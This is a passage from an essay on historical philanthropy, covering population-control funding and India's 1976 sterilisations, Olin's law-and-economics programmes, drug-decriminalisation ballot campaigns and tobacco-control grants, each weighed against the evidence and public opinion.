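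The pill's benefits were still very large. States began letting unmarried women under 21 get the pill at different times, so economists can compare women who had early access with those who did not. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* reports that women with earlier access were 10% to 20% more likely to be in college at 21 and had higher earnings into their forties. Marginal Revolution University's *Women Working* summarises work by the economist Martha Bailey, who argues that control over when to have children mattered more than having fewer. The economist Caitlin Myers thinks legal abortion explains more of the delay in marriage and motherhood than the pill does.

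### Ahead of the law more than the public

Most Americans had approved of birth control for at least fifteen years when McCormick wrote her first cheque:

| Year | Question | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Should government clinics provide birth control to married people who want it? | 73% |
| 1938 | Are you in favour of birth control? (women only) | 79% |
| 1943 | Should all married women have access to birth control? (women only) | nearly 85% |
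| 1960 | Should birth-control information be available to anyone who wants it? | 72% |

The 1937 figure is Gallup's, as cited in *Conscience* (2018), a Catholic magazine that supports contraception. The next figure is from the *Ladies' Home Journal*, as cited in Stix's *Birth Control and the Public Health* (1938). The 1943 figure is from a *Fortune* poll described in *The Saturday Evening Post*'s "The 150-Year Battle Over Birth Control" (2023). The 1960 figure is also Gallup's, as cited in *The Palimpsest*'s "Gallups galore". Only 14% disagreed in that poll.

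Legislators lagged behind public opinion on birth control. In *The Status of Birth Control*, Sanger (1938) quoted a judge who wrote that a statute may stand "long after a majority would repeal it". The gap persisted into the mid-1960s, when a Gallup poll for the Population Council found 63% in favour of federal aid for birth-control programmes and 28% against, according to Time's *Ahead of Washington*.

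But in Massachusetts, where Pincus worked, voters refused in 1942 and 1948 to let doctors prescribe contraception to married women, after the Catholic Church campaigned against both proposals. Pollsters had also not asked about a daily hormone pill, and most of their questions concerned married people. Even so, McCormick is a poor example of a donor defying the public, because most Americans already wanted what she was funding. The obstacles she overcame were old laws, timid companies and a well-organised minority.

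### Rockefeller, Ford and the fear of famine

Rockefeller 3rd thought a catastrophe was coming and that his family was partly to blame. The Rockefeller Foundation's health programmes had cut death rates in poor countries, and birth rates had not fallen to match. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council* describes how he gathered a panel of experts, who warned him that religion and politics would complicate any attempt to change birth rates. The foundation declined to take up the subject, so he started the Population Council himself in November 1952 with $100,000 and soon added $1.25 million. Its first administrator, Frederick Osborn, had founded the American Eugenics Society.

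Ford became the Council's most important backer. It supplied more than 40% of its budget between 1954 and 1968, and $94 million over the Council's first 23 years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Population Control Movement*. Government money followed. Rockefeller lobbied Dean Rusk, who had run the Rockefeller Foundation before becoming Secretary of State, and between 1965 and 1972 the US foreign-aid agency's annual population budget rose from about $10 million to $123 million.

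The experts' fears rested on a theory that Frank Notestein, a Princeton demographer, did much to develop. As a country modernises, its death rate falls before its birth rate does, and the population grows quickly in between. In Europe the birth rate eventually fell as people became richer. Demographers worried that in Asia, supporting the extra people would use up the savings that countries needed to get richer, so the birth rate would stay high until famine raised the death rate again.

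Economists also used calculations to argue for population control. President Johnson said in 1965 that less than $5 spent on population control was worth $100 spent on economic growth. Figures like this depended heavily on discounting, which counts future money for less than present money. A child needs money for food and schooling right away and earns nothing for perhaps fifteen years. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar earned fifteen years from now counts for 24 cents, so almost any poor child can appear to be a financial loss.

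By 1970 the forecasts had become extreme. *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a review of the literature, quotes a warning that the world could have nearly 18 billion people by 2050, more than half the number it could keep alive at the edge of starvation. The 1970 population of 3.7 billion would reach about that size if it grew 2% a year for 80 years (3.7 × 1.02⁸⁰ ≈ 18). But the growth rate was already peaking, and the United Nations now expects a little under 10 billion people in 2050.

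The best-known forecaster was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose *The Population Bomb* (1968) said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), a polemic in the Hindu nationalist weekly *Organiser*, cites his prediction that the dead would include 65 million Americans and says that foundation officials shared his beliefs. The article exaggerates his importance to the donors, because the Ford Foundation had been funding population work on the advice of more cautious demographers for more than a decade before his book appeared.

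The demographers were right about population, which doubled between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, but wrong to expect a general collapse in food supply. Famines did kill people, including in Bangladesh in 1974, but the collapse never came. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972, largely because of new varieties that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations had helped develop.

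Birth control probably made some difference to the size of India's population, but it is unlikely to be why the predicted famine never happened. The growth that was supposed to cause the famine continued, from about 550 million people in 1971 to more than 1.4 billion now.

### Ford in India

Indian leaders worried about overpopulation without American prompting. A Congress party planning committee warned in 1940 that the "inferior social strata" were outbreeding the upper castes, and India's first five-year plan included family planning before Ford made a population grant there. But the health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, was a follower of Mahatma Gandhi, who accepted only abstinence as birth control.

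According to Prakash's *The Emergency Package*, Douglas Ensminger, Ford's chief in Delhi, changed her mind in 1955. He first got Rockefeller to promise to personally pay for two consultants, so that they would not seem to represent either foundation, and then persuaded her to ask for expert advice. The consultants, one of whom was Notestein, recommended a family planning board, and the government created one in 1956.

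Ford gave the health ministry $300,000 in 1959. Ford's staff then proposed $12 million more, and the trustees approved $5 million. The money paid for training, research, pilot projects, consultants and equipment. Ford also promoted intrauterine devices and cheap condoms. One of its consultants devised a campaign in which an elephant named Lal Tikon, or Red Triangle, walked from village to village handing out leaflets with her trunk.

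India's own family planning budget for 1961 to 1966 was 270 million rupees, or about $57 million, more than ten times Ford's $5 million. Ford's influence was greater than its share of the spending, because it could pay quickly for things the Indian treasury was slow to approve, and its consultants worked inside the health ministry. In 1965 a Population Council employee reported hearing several Indians say that the government "does whatever the Ford Foundation says it should do" on family planning. This is hearsay, but The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* also describes a public belief that Ford's help came with conditions, including a national population programme.

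The programme increasingly measured success by how many people it sterilised or fitted with contraceptive devices. Officials paid village leaders to promote small families. In Maharashtra they set up vasectomy camps with a carnival atmosphere, partly to create group pressure. Surgeons performed 172,000 sterilisations in 1962. The ministry encouraged mobile teams to reach patients in institutions for leprosy and mental illness. During a food crisis in 1966, President Johnson used American grain shipments to press India to do more.

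Indian officials and Ford's staff were already discussing coercion. The planning minister, Asoka Mehta, compared the work to a war in which "we cannot be choosy, some will get hurt". In 1970 Ford's staff sent the Indian government a report that considered compulsory sterilisation and changes to tax and property law. They admitted that some of these measures might seem "harsh or punitive" but thought the problem's urgency "may well warrant action along these lines".

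In the 1950s Harvard researchers, partly funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, offered contraceptives to villagers in Punjab, but the birth rate hardly changed. Mahmood Mamdani later visited one of the villages and reported in *The Myth of Population Control* (1972) that many families had accepted the contraceptive tablets out of politeness and never used them. They wanted children to work the land and to support them in old age.

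### The Emergency

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes. The health minister, Karan Singh, had told a United Nations conference in 1974 that "development is the best contraceptive", but in April 1976 he announced a policy that raised the payments for sterilisation and allowed states to make it compulsory.

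Officials gave sterilisation quotas to civil servants, train conductors and policemen. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the main critical history of population control, says that people who refused could lose irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care and pay rises (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Some places offered land to people who accepted sterilisation or "motivated" others to, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Police also rounded men up, and in Delhi they fired on crowds protesting against slum clearance and sterilisation. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* notes that the campaign fell hardest on the poor and on lower castes.

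Surgeons in India sterilised more than 8 million people between April 1976 and March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. Roughly three-quarters were men. Some people wanted the operation or the payment, and no reliable figure exists for how many had no real choice. The Shah Commission, which the next government appointed to investigate the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation.

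Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her party won no seats in Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, and sterilisation was one of the main reasons voters gave. The number of operations fell below a million the following year. Under Reich's discovery argument, the election would count as the public rejecting a failed experiment, but it came after 8 million operations, and a vasectomy is hard to reverse.

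### How much the foundations were to blame

No foundation paid the police or set the quotas of 1976. Ensminger had left Delhi six years earlier. Oscar Harkavy, who ran Ford's population programme from 1963 to 1980, later called the Emergency a unique phase in which outside consultants had no part. Connelly rejects this defence. He argues that Western experts and donors spent two decades treating other people's fertility as a number for governments to reduce, and that the targets and payments they supported brought governments close to coercion.

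Williams's *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* draws on the Shah Commission's archive and attributes more of the sterilisation programme to the Indian government's own decisions. It argues that the government saw sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty, and expanded the programme because Gandhi had tied the Emergency's legitimacy to ending poverty. Prakash also stresses that Indian elites chose population control over land reform, which would have required them to give up more.

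Both accounts can be mostly right. Williams's argument depends on officials already believing that India could not develop without controlling its population, and the foundations had spent heavily to establish that belief. But Indian planners had held similar views since the 1930s, and without American donors India would probably still have had a family planning programme, though a smaller one with fewer trained staff. The use of force in 1976 required an authoritarian government. The foundations deserve a substantial share of the blame for the targets, but much less for the force used to meet them.

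### Acting on a forecast of disaster

This is the historical case most like funding work against catastrophic risks. The donors had no commercial interest in the outcome and relied on leading experts. They believed that a disaster was coming within decades, that the public had not grasped it, and that waiting for proof would be fatal. For twenty years the population figures seemed to support them, but those figures tested only the forecast of growth and were almost no evidence about famine. Similarly, accurate forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do might be little evidence for forecasts of the harm those systems will cause.

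The people affected by these programmes had little say in them. In May 1973 about two dozen experts met at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como to discuss family planning in poor countries. None was a woman, and only two came from those countries, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. They expected the United Nations conference in Bucharest the next year to endorse their programme, but feminists and delegates from newly independent states rejected targets for reducing births. Rockefeller surprised the conference by calling for a "deep and probing reappraisal" and for more attention to women. The objections were therefore public, and one of the movement's founders had accepted them, two years before India's worst year of sterilisations.

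The donors were wrong about famine, but that alone did not make them reckless, because a one-in-five chance of mass starvation would have justified a great deal of spending. It matters more whether their measures would still be justified if the forecast failed. A clinic that offers contraception to women who want it is useful whether or not a famine is coming, but only a famine could justify threatening to take away a man's ration card unless he is sterilised, and even a famine probably would not.

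Defenders of family planning can therefore point to lasting benefits. The best evidence comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. Starting in 1977, trained local women visited homes in about half the villages there and offered a choice of contraceptives. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that fertility in those villages fell to about 15% below that in the comparison villages, and that women's health and children's survival improved. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that most of the worldwide fall in births happened because people wanted fewer children, and that programmes contributed little. Even if he is right about birth rates, choosing when to have a child is valuable in itself.

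Ford eventually adopted that view. It reorganised its programme around women's health in 1990 and spent $5.5 million on work related to the 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, where 179 governments approved a plan based on reproductive rights. In India, women now undergo 93% of sterilisations.

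## Law and economics and drug decriminalisation, 1974 to 2024

Most people have made up their minds about abolition and eugenics, but they still disagree about law and economics and drug decriminalisation, two causes that American donors took up in the late twentieth century. Conservative foundations paid to spread economic reasoning through law schools and the federal courts, where judges of both parties now use it. Liberal and libertarian donors paid for ballot measures to relax drug laws. Marijuana is now legal in about half the states, but Oregon brought back criminal penalties for other drugs less than four years after removing them.

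### What law and economics claims

Law and economics treats legal rules as prices. If careless people have to pay for the injuries they cause, carelessness becomes more expensive and people take more care. Many scholars in the field also recommend whichever rule is most efficient, meaning the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, describe its standard applications:

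- **Accidents.** People should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance of it. A $100 fence that removes a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury is worth building, because the expected loss is $200. A $300 fence is not.
- **Contracts.** Suppose a seller has promised a machine for $100 to a buyer who values it at $120, and someone else offers $150. If the seller breaks the contract and pays the first buyer $20, the seller gains $30 and the first buyer loses nothing. Courts should therefore require compensation but no further penalty.
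- **Crime.** If the police catch one offender in ten, a $1,000 fine costs the average offender $100. Deterring a crime worth $150 to the offender takes a fine of more than $1,500, or better policing.

Critics object that judging laws by efficiency leaves out who gains. In the contract example, the efficiency test gives the same result whether the extra $30 goes to a rich seller or a poor one. Early scholars also often criticised unions, environmental rules and antitrust law, which gave the field a conservative reputation even though its economics was mainstream.

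The law professor Henry Manne founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami in 1974. Hardly anyone outside universities had an opinion on law and economics then, so the cause met public indifference rather than opposition.

### Olin and the law schools

John M. Olin made his fortune in chemicals and ammunition. He and William Simon, a former Treasury Secretary who led his foundation, thought law and economics could discourage courts and legislatures from damaging prosperity, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. Militarist Monitor's critical profile, *John M. Olin Foundation*, quotes James Piereson, the foundation's executive director, describing the programmes as "a way into the law schools". Piereson told the political scientist Steven Teles that a dean would have refused a programme in conservative constitutional law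 but saw law and economics as neutral. This was less deceptive than it sounds, because the centres carried Olin's name and many of the professors they supported were not conservatives.

The Olin Foundation had spent about $70 million on law and economics by the time it closed in 2005. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* divides this into $50 million for scholarship within law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes. Harvard received $18 million, according to passages from Jane Mayer's *Dark Money* reproduced in *Posts of Quotes* (2025). That probably includes a $10 million gift in 2003, which Harvard Law School (2003) called the largest foundation grant in its history. Nearly eighty law schools taught the subject by 1990. In 1993 the Alliance for Justice, a liberal group, warned that "a small wealthy group" was trying to change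 American justice, and reported that Olin was paying students thousands of dollars to study law and economics.

Olin also helped pay for the Federalist Society, which conservative students at Yale and Chicago founded in 1982. The students had asked the foundation for money to open a national office, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Patience of Conservative Philanthropy and Our Federal Court System*. Mayer puts Olin's total support at $5.5 million. The society later supplied Donald Trump's shortlist of Supreme Court candidates.

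Philanthropy Roundtable doubts that law and economics would have become established without Olin. That seems too strong, since Ronald Coase and Gary Becker had published the field's founding papers in the 1960s and the University of Chicago was already teaching it. Olin's money probably had more effect on how many centres opened at elite schools, and how soon.

### Economics lessons for judges

Manne began teaching a two-week economics course to federal judges in 1976. His centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. But one instructor recalled that Manne gave liberal economists topics they knew little about, and a former director remembered Samuelson lecturing mostly on personal investments. Judges from both parties, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised the course, and 40% of federal judges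 had attended by 1990.

Much of the money came from companies and pro-business foundations. Manne once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing what the course could do for antitrust law, and all eleven paid. He admitted judges in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting the ones a donor wanted to influence.

That rule later helped Ash and colleagues estimate the course's effects from about 200,000 appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. Judges who never attended differed from those who did, so the main analysis leaves them out. It compares the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues who attended in other years. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should face similar ones. The course was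 also oversubscribed until the late 1980s, and late applicants had to wait for another session, so when a judge attended was partly luck.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | up 0.3 standard deviations, fading over time |
| Votes against federal labour and environmental agencies | up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Chance that a convicted defendant goes to prison | up about 6 percentage points |
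| Length of prison sentence | up about 20% |

The effect on votes against agencies is surprisingly large for a two-week course, and there is some reason to doubt it. In several versions of the analysis, judges had started to vote against agencies more often in the three years before they attended. Some may have signed up because they were already losing faith in regulators. Other versions show no such trend and still find the effect, but the effect disappears if courts and years with more cases count for more. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Ash and colleagues also claimed that the course made judges more lenient on antitrust, as Manne had promised the corporations. The 2024 version had only about 100 antitrust cases and found mostly weak and uncertain effects.

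The most cautious estimate is that the course made a conservative vote in an economic case five percentage points more likely. With 40% of appeal judges attending, that would raise the average across all appeal judges by two points, a tenth of the twenty-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. This figure is more believable, and still a large effect for a modest programme.

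It is harder to argue that anyone planned the longer sentences. If the estimates are right, donors who wanted less government helped to send more people to prison. But the course said little about criminal law, and according to the former director, Friedman always began by talking about legalising recreational drugs. The increase in imprisonment was smaller for drug crimes and not statistically significant.

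None of this shows whether the rulings got better. A judge who votes against the Environmental Protection Agency more often is improving the law only if the agency had been winning cases it should have lost. Reich's discovery argument also requires that the public be able to reject an experiment, and it had little chance to reject this one. Federal judges serve for life, and few voters could have known that a two-week seminar had influenced a ruling on water pollution. In 2000, senators proposed restricting privately funded seminars for judges, but the bill failed.

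### Why some conservative money worked

Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) devotes a chapter to projects that failed. From 1973, business donors set up conservative law firms to fight environmentalists and consumer groups in court. Most covered a single region and took direction from local businessmen. They often filed briefs in other people's cases instead of finding their own clients. They also found that companies favour regulation when it hurts their competitors. In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz told the Scaife Foundation that the firms would achieve little until conservatives could recruit the best law students and compete in the law schools.

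Manne had failures too. He could not raise the money for a new law school in Rochester, New York, and he moved his centre twice, from Miami to Emory University and then to George Mason.

In Teles's account, the donors spread their money across several projects, backed people they trusted, kept giving for decades without demanding quick results, and learned from what went wrong. He doesn't think they succeeded by following a master plan. It can take a long time to know what has worked. Olin started a fellowship in 1997 to help conservatives become law professors, and years later Teles still thought it too early to judge.

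Conservatives had copied much of this from their opponents. The Ford Foundation had paid for liberal public-interest law firms and law-school clinics, which became the model for the conservative firms of the 1970s. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian firm founded in 1991, chose sympathetic clients and built up precedents gradually, much as the NAACP had done against segregation. It used this method to challenge business licensing rules and defend school vouchers. The method works equally well for ending school segregation and for weakening business regulation, so funders can't use its success to judge whether a cause is right.

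### Marijuana at the ballot box

In 1996 the financier George Soros and Peter Lewis, who ran the insurance company Progressive, each gave roughly half a million dollars to California's Proposition 215, which allowed patients to use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation. Volunteers had not been collecting enough signatures, and the money paid for professionals to collect the rest. The measure passed with about 56% of the vote. Soros, Lewis and John Sperling, the founder of the University of Phoenix, then financed similar measures elsewhere, but some failed. In 2002 Arizona voters rejected their measure to decriminalise marijuana, and Ohio voters rejected their measure to offer drug offenders treatment instead of jail.

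The donors had started with medical marijuana, which voters already accepted. In 1995, 25% of Americans thought marijuana should be legal and 73% thought it should not, according to the Gallup series in Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025*. But when Gallup asked in 1999 about letting doctors prescribe it, 73% were in favour.

Support for full legalisation had risen to 31% by 2000 and 48% by 2012, when Colorado and Washington voted to legalise recreational use. Lewis was one of the largest donors to the Washington campaign. Support jumped to 58% in 2013 and slipped to 51% in 2014. It reached 70% in 2023 but fell to 64% in 2025, mostly because Republicans turned against legalisation, as Marijuana Moment's *Majority Of Americans Still Back Marijuana Legalization* reports. The ballot campaigns may have helped change people's minds, but Gallup's *Grassroots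 Support for Legalizing Marijuana Hits Record 70%* found the same level of support in states with and without legal marijuana, which suggests that most of the change had other causes.

Massachusetts legalised recreational marijuana in 2016 with 53.7% of the vote (Martinelli, 2026, *Only One of Massachusetts’ 351 Cities and Towns Backs Marijuana Repeal*). In November 2026, in the first statewide vote on ending legal sales, about three-quarters of voters chose to keep them. The main group behind the repeal had spent more than $3.7 million (High Times, *The Midterms Were Very Good for Legal Weed. Here’s Everything That Changed*). The repeal would have left possession of small amounts legal, so voters were not deciding whether to return to arrests. Still, support had grown firmer in the ten years since legalisation.

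### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon's Measure 110 went much further. From February 2021, possessing a small amount of any drug, including heroin and fentanyl, carried a fine of at most $100, which people could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. Selling drugs remained a crime. The measure also moved marijuana tax revenue into addiction treatment.

The Drug Policy Alliance, a New York organisation that Soros had long funded, paid for most of the campaign. Ballotpedia's *Oregon ballot measure campaigns raised over $25.3 million* (2020) reports that supporters raised nearly $6 million, including $5 million from the Alliance and $500,000 from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's organisation. The organisers told Marijuana Moment during the campaign that Oregonians had made more than 83% of the contributions. That percentage refers to the number of gifts, half of which were $50 or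 less. Most of the money came from New York. Opponents raised $95,000, according to The Columbian's *Oregon decriminalizes possession of street drugs, becoming first in nation*.

Before the vote, three Oregon officials objected that the Alliance had not "meaningfully" consulted people who worked in addiction treatment (OPB, 2020). They also feared that voters would think the measure had solved the shortage of treatment and would then refuse to raise alcohol taxes to pay for more. The measure passed with 58.5% of the vote.

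The state was slow to distribute the treatment money, and much of it reached providers only in 2022. Very few people who received tickets called the hotline. Meanwhile, people were using drugs openly in central Portland, and overdose deaths were rising fast.

Researchers disagree about whether the measure caused any of those deaths. The economist Noah Spencer estimated in 2023 that it led to 182 additional deaths in 2021, about 23% more than he would expect without it. Spruha Joshi and colleagues found no effect in the first year. Both studies compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier death rates resembled Oregon's, a method that works only if nothing else changed in Oregon at the same time. But fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, had reached the eastern states years earlier and was spreading through Oregon's drug supply just as the measure took effect. In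 2024 Michael Zoorob and colleagues used laboratory tests of seized drugs to track when fentanyl took over in each state. When they adjusted for its spread, the association between the measure and higher death rates disappeared.

Zoorob's study is the most convincing of these because it directly addresses the main alternative explanation, though it can't rule out a small effect. The argument continues in Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026), which accuses a Manhattan Institute researcher of overstating the evidence against decriminalisation.

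Voters turned against the measure without waiting for the studies. In August 2023 an Emerson College poll found that 56% of Oregonians wanted to repeal it completely, though an anti-legalisation group had paid for the poll. Wealthy Oregonians, including Nike co-founder Phil Knight, financed a campaign for a new ballot measure to restore criminal penalties, but the legislature acted first. In March 2024 it made possession a crime again by large majorities in both chambers, and the change took effect that September.

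Overdose deaths then fell, from about 1,800 in 2023 to more than 1,500 in 2024 and a preliminary 1,100 in 2025, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Overdose deaths in Oregon drop second year in a row* (2026). This decline should not be credited to the new law, because deaths had been falling nationally since mid-2023. Willamette Week's *Overdose Deaths Plummet but Oregon Rate Still High* (2026) notes that both the peak and the decline came slightly later on the West Coast.

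The new law also paid counties to offer "deflection", which lets people avoid prosecution by entering treatment. Willamette Week's *After Anemic Early Results, Multnomah County Updated Its Program* (2026) found that the deflection centre in Portland's county received only one or two people a day on average, and that few of them got the treatment the programme required.

### Winning before support is firm

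In a tally of unpopular causes, marijuana could count as a success and Measure 110 as a failure, although many of the same donors supported both. Part of the difference was bad luck, because fentanyl would have made any drug policy look bad in 2021. But support for Measure 110 was also weaker than the vote suggested. The campaign committee called itself More Treatment for a Better Oregon, and many people who voted for more treatment probably cared much less about ending arrests. The opponents had almost no money, so voters heard little of the case against the measure until after it passed, when they could see people smoking fentanyl on the pavement and the treatment had not yet arrived.

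Marijuana campaigners had lost several statewide votes by 2012, which forced them to find out what voters would accept. Campaigners for same-sex marriage lost far more statewide votes. The Drug Policy Alliance won drug decriminalisation in Oregon in 2020 at its first attempt. In a closer contest, the measure might have failed, or its supporters might have had to open treatment places before removing the penalties.

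## Tobacco control since 1964

Oregon's drug reformers changed the law before most voters had settled on the idea, whereas anti-smoking campaigners spent nearly thirty years on public opinion before a large foundation gave them substantial help. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a New Jersey health foundation built on the Johnson & Johnson fortune, began funding tobacco control in 1991 and had spent nearly $700 million on it by 2009. Admirers often list this among philanthropy's great successes. Smoking did fall, but it is much harder to show how much of the decline the foundation caused.

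### Scientists and citizens came first

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published evidence that smoking caused cancer, and much larger studies supported it in the 1950s. The American Cancer Society, a charity that relied on public donations, followed nearly 190,000 men in one of these studies. In 1964, when about 42% of American adults smoked, US Surgeon General Luther Terry issued a report that treated the link as established. According to The Bridgespan Group's *Tobacco Control*, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

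Private donors were therefore ahead of the public on tobacco in the 1950s, but they were mostly ordinary people giving to a cancer charity.

In the 1970s non-smokers began to form groups, funded mostly by concerned citizens, that asked city councils and legislatures to restrict smoking in shared spaces. Minnesota restricted it in private workplaces in 1975, and Berkeley, California, restricted it in restaurants in 1977. California's voters rejected statewide restrictions in 1978 and 1980, so campaigners went back to working city by city. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke caused lung cancer in non-smokers. Airlines had to end smoking on nearly all domestic flights by 1990, and more than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances to protect non-smokers by 1992.

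Government money also arrived before the foundation's. California began a large prevention programme in 1989, funded by a new cigarette tax. In 1991 the National Cancer Institute started paying for local work in 17 states, according to the National Academies. The foundation's first big tobacco grants followed in 1992, 28 years after Terry's report.

### What the public thought in 1991

In October 1991, 67% of Americans thought workplaces should set aside areas for smoking, 24% wanted a total ban and 8% wanted no restrictions, according to Gallup's *Tobacco and Smoking*. About nine in ten therefore supported some restriction on smoking at work, but most did not want a total ban.

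Ballots are better evidence than polls on cigarette taxes, because voters knew the tax would take effect if it passed. Californians approved an extra 25 cents a pack in 1988 with about 58% of the vote, although the tobacco industry spent roughly $20 million opposing it. Massachusetts voters approved the same increase in 1992 with about 54%. These are only two states, and neither grows much tobacco. About a quarter of American adults smoked in 1991, so most of those who voted for the tax would never pay it.

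On the whole, the public agreed with the foundation's aim and ranked it low. Opposition was limited to one of its later policies, complete indoor bans, and it faded over the next twenty years:

| Year | Want a total ban in restaurants | Want a total ban in workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17% | 17% |
| 2000 | 47% | 37% |
| 2005 | 54% | 41% |
| 2010 | 59% | 44% |

The restaurant figures for 1987 and 2000 are from Gallup's *Smoking in Restaurants Frowned on by Many Americans*. The change probably had several causes. Gallup (2010) notes that there were fewer smokers to object, and that the share of people who considered second-hand smoke a significant risk rose from 36% in 1994 to 55%. People may also have come to support the bans once they were in force. After Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004, 83% of Irish smokers called the law good or very good.

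Bars were the exception, as New York City banned smoking in them in 2003, when only 23% of Americans favoured such a ban. But campaigners had a stronger justification than most people who override a majority, because bar staff were breathing the smoke. They were also not trying to outlaw cigarettes, which Gallup found only 16% of Americans wanted in 2005.

### Where the money went

Steven Schroeder, a doctor who became the foundation's president in 1990, made tobacco a priority. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013), in which Soskis reviewed the foundation's own evaluations, describes four main kinds of spending:

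- **Policy research.** A $5 million programme began in 1992 to study which laws reduce smoking. A $38 million successor also covered alcohol and illegal drugs, and another $19.2 million went to research on young people.
- **SmokeLess States.** This was the largest programme, at about $99 million, though the foundation's documents also give $88 million and $104 million. From 1994 it funded coalitions that eventually covered 48 states, usually based at a health charity. After 2000 they worked only on changing policy.
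- **The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.** The foundation set up this national advocacy group in 1996 with $20 million, then added $50 million in 1999 and $14 million in 2004.
- **Help with quitting.** About $86 million paid for trials of treatments and for persuading doctors and insurers to offer them. From 1996 the main national report card on health plans included whether doctors had advised smokers to quit.

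These come to about $330 million, or a little under half of the total. The rest went to many smaller programmes.

Other foundations gave much less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (1996) reported that the California Wellness Foundation had spent more than $4 million publicising the industry's attempts to weaken tobacco laws. Several foundations and health charities also contributed to the Campaign's first $33 million.

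The 1969 tax law barred the foundation from paying for lobbying, so the foundation required the state coalitions to find matching money from other donors. The coalitions used that money to lobby. This was legal, but it meant the foundation's grants helped pass laws it could not have lobbied for itself.

The Campaign's most controversial work was on the lawsuits that states had brought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. It helped negotiate a national settlement with the tobacco companies, and by many accounts acted as the White House's representative. Many activists opposed any negotiation with the industry. The settlement failed in the Senate, and 46 states accepted a weaker one in 1998, worth $206 billion over 25 years. Soskis found that people in the movement largely regarded the 1998 settlement as a major disappointment.

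### From a research grant to a cigarette tax

In 1993 the foundation gave one of its first research grants to Frank Chaloupka, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research*, Chaloupka (2009) recalls that most people then thought taxes would not affect smoking, because smokers were addicted.

Economists measure the effect of price with an elasticity, the percentage change in consumption divided by the percentage change in price. Most estimates for cigarettes fall between −0.25 and −0.5. At those values, a new 40-cent tax on a $4 pack raises the price by 10%, and people smoke 2.5% to 5% fewer cigarettes. About half of that reduction comes from people who quit or never start, and the rest from smokers who cut down. The long-run effect is about twice the immediate one, because addicted people adjust slowly.

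Young people respond more strongly to price than older smokers do, partly because they have less money and have smoked for less time. Harris and Chan estimated in 1999 that a 10% price rise reduced smoking by about 10% among people aged 15 to 17, but by only 3% among those aged 27 to 29. Teenage smoking rose after Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by about a quarter in April 1993 and its rivals followed. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Jonathan Zinman attributed more than a quarter of the increase to the price cuts.

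Advocates needed figures that legislators could use. Chaloupka briefed state coalitions, testified to legislators and worked with the Campaign. Its president, Matthew Myers, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) that the Campaign could estimate the effects of any proposed state tax within an hour. Without that help, he said, "four scientists would've seen" a typical study.

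Some of the resulting figures looked more precise than they were. In January 2005 the Campaign issued a separate press release for every state on the benefits of fully funding tobacco prevention. According to the releases, Maine could keep 19,870 children from smoking and save 6,350 of them from an early death, while Oregon's figures were 25,750 and 8,240. In both states the number of deaths prevented is 32% of the number of children kept from smoking, so the death estimates were not separate findings. Chaloupka and his colleague John Tauras, who made the estimates at the Campaign's request, had evidently applied the same rate to every state.

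Thirty-five states with SmokeLess States coalitions raised their cigarette taxes by an average of 51 cents during the programme. The foundation's evaluators concluded that its research had proved that taxes work and had been "pivotal" to their adoption.

Research on how cigarette prices affect smoking predated the foundation's grants. By 1982, Eugene Lewit and colleagues had found that teenagers were about three times as responsive to cigarette prices as adults. Chaloupka had published on prices in 1991, before he had a grant, and California had already raised its cigarette tax partly for health reasons. The foundation paid for better estimates and, more importantly, for people to take them to state capitals. Legislators also had a financial reason to listen, since cigarette taxes raise money.

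### How the model turns laws into lives

*The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes* (Chaloupka, Levy and Huang, 2011) gives the best-known estimate of what these policies achieved, using a computer model called SimSmoke.

1. It starts with the American population of 1993, divided by age into people who smoke, used to smoke or have never smoked. Each year some people are born, start smoking, quit, relapse or die, at rates that depend on their age.
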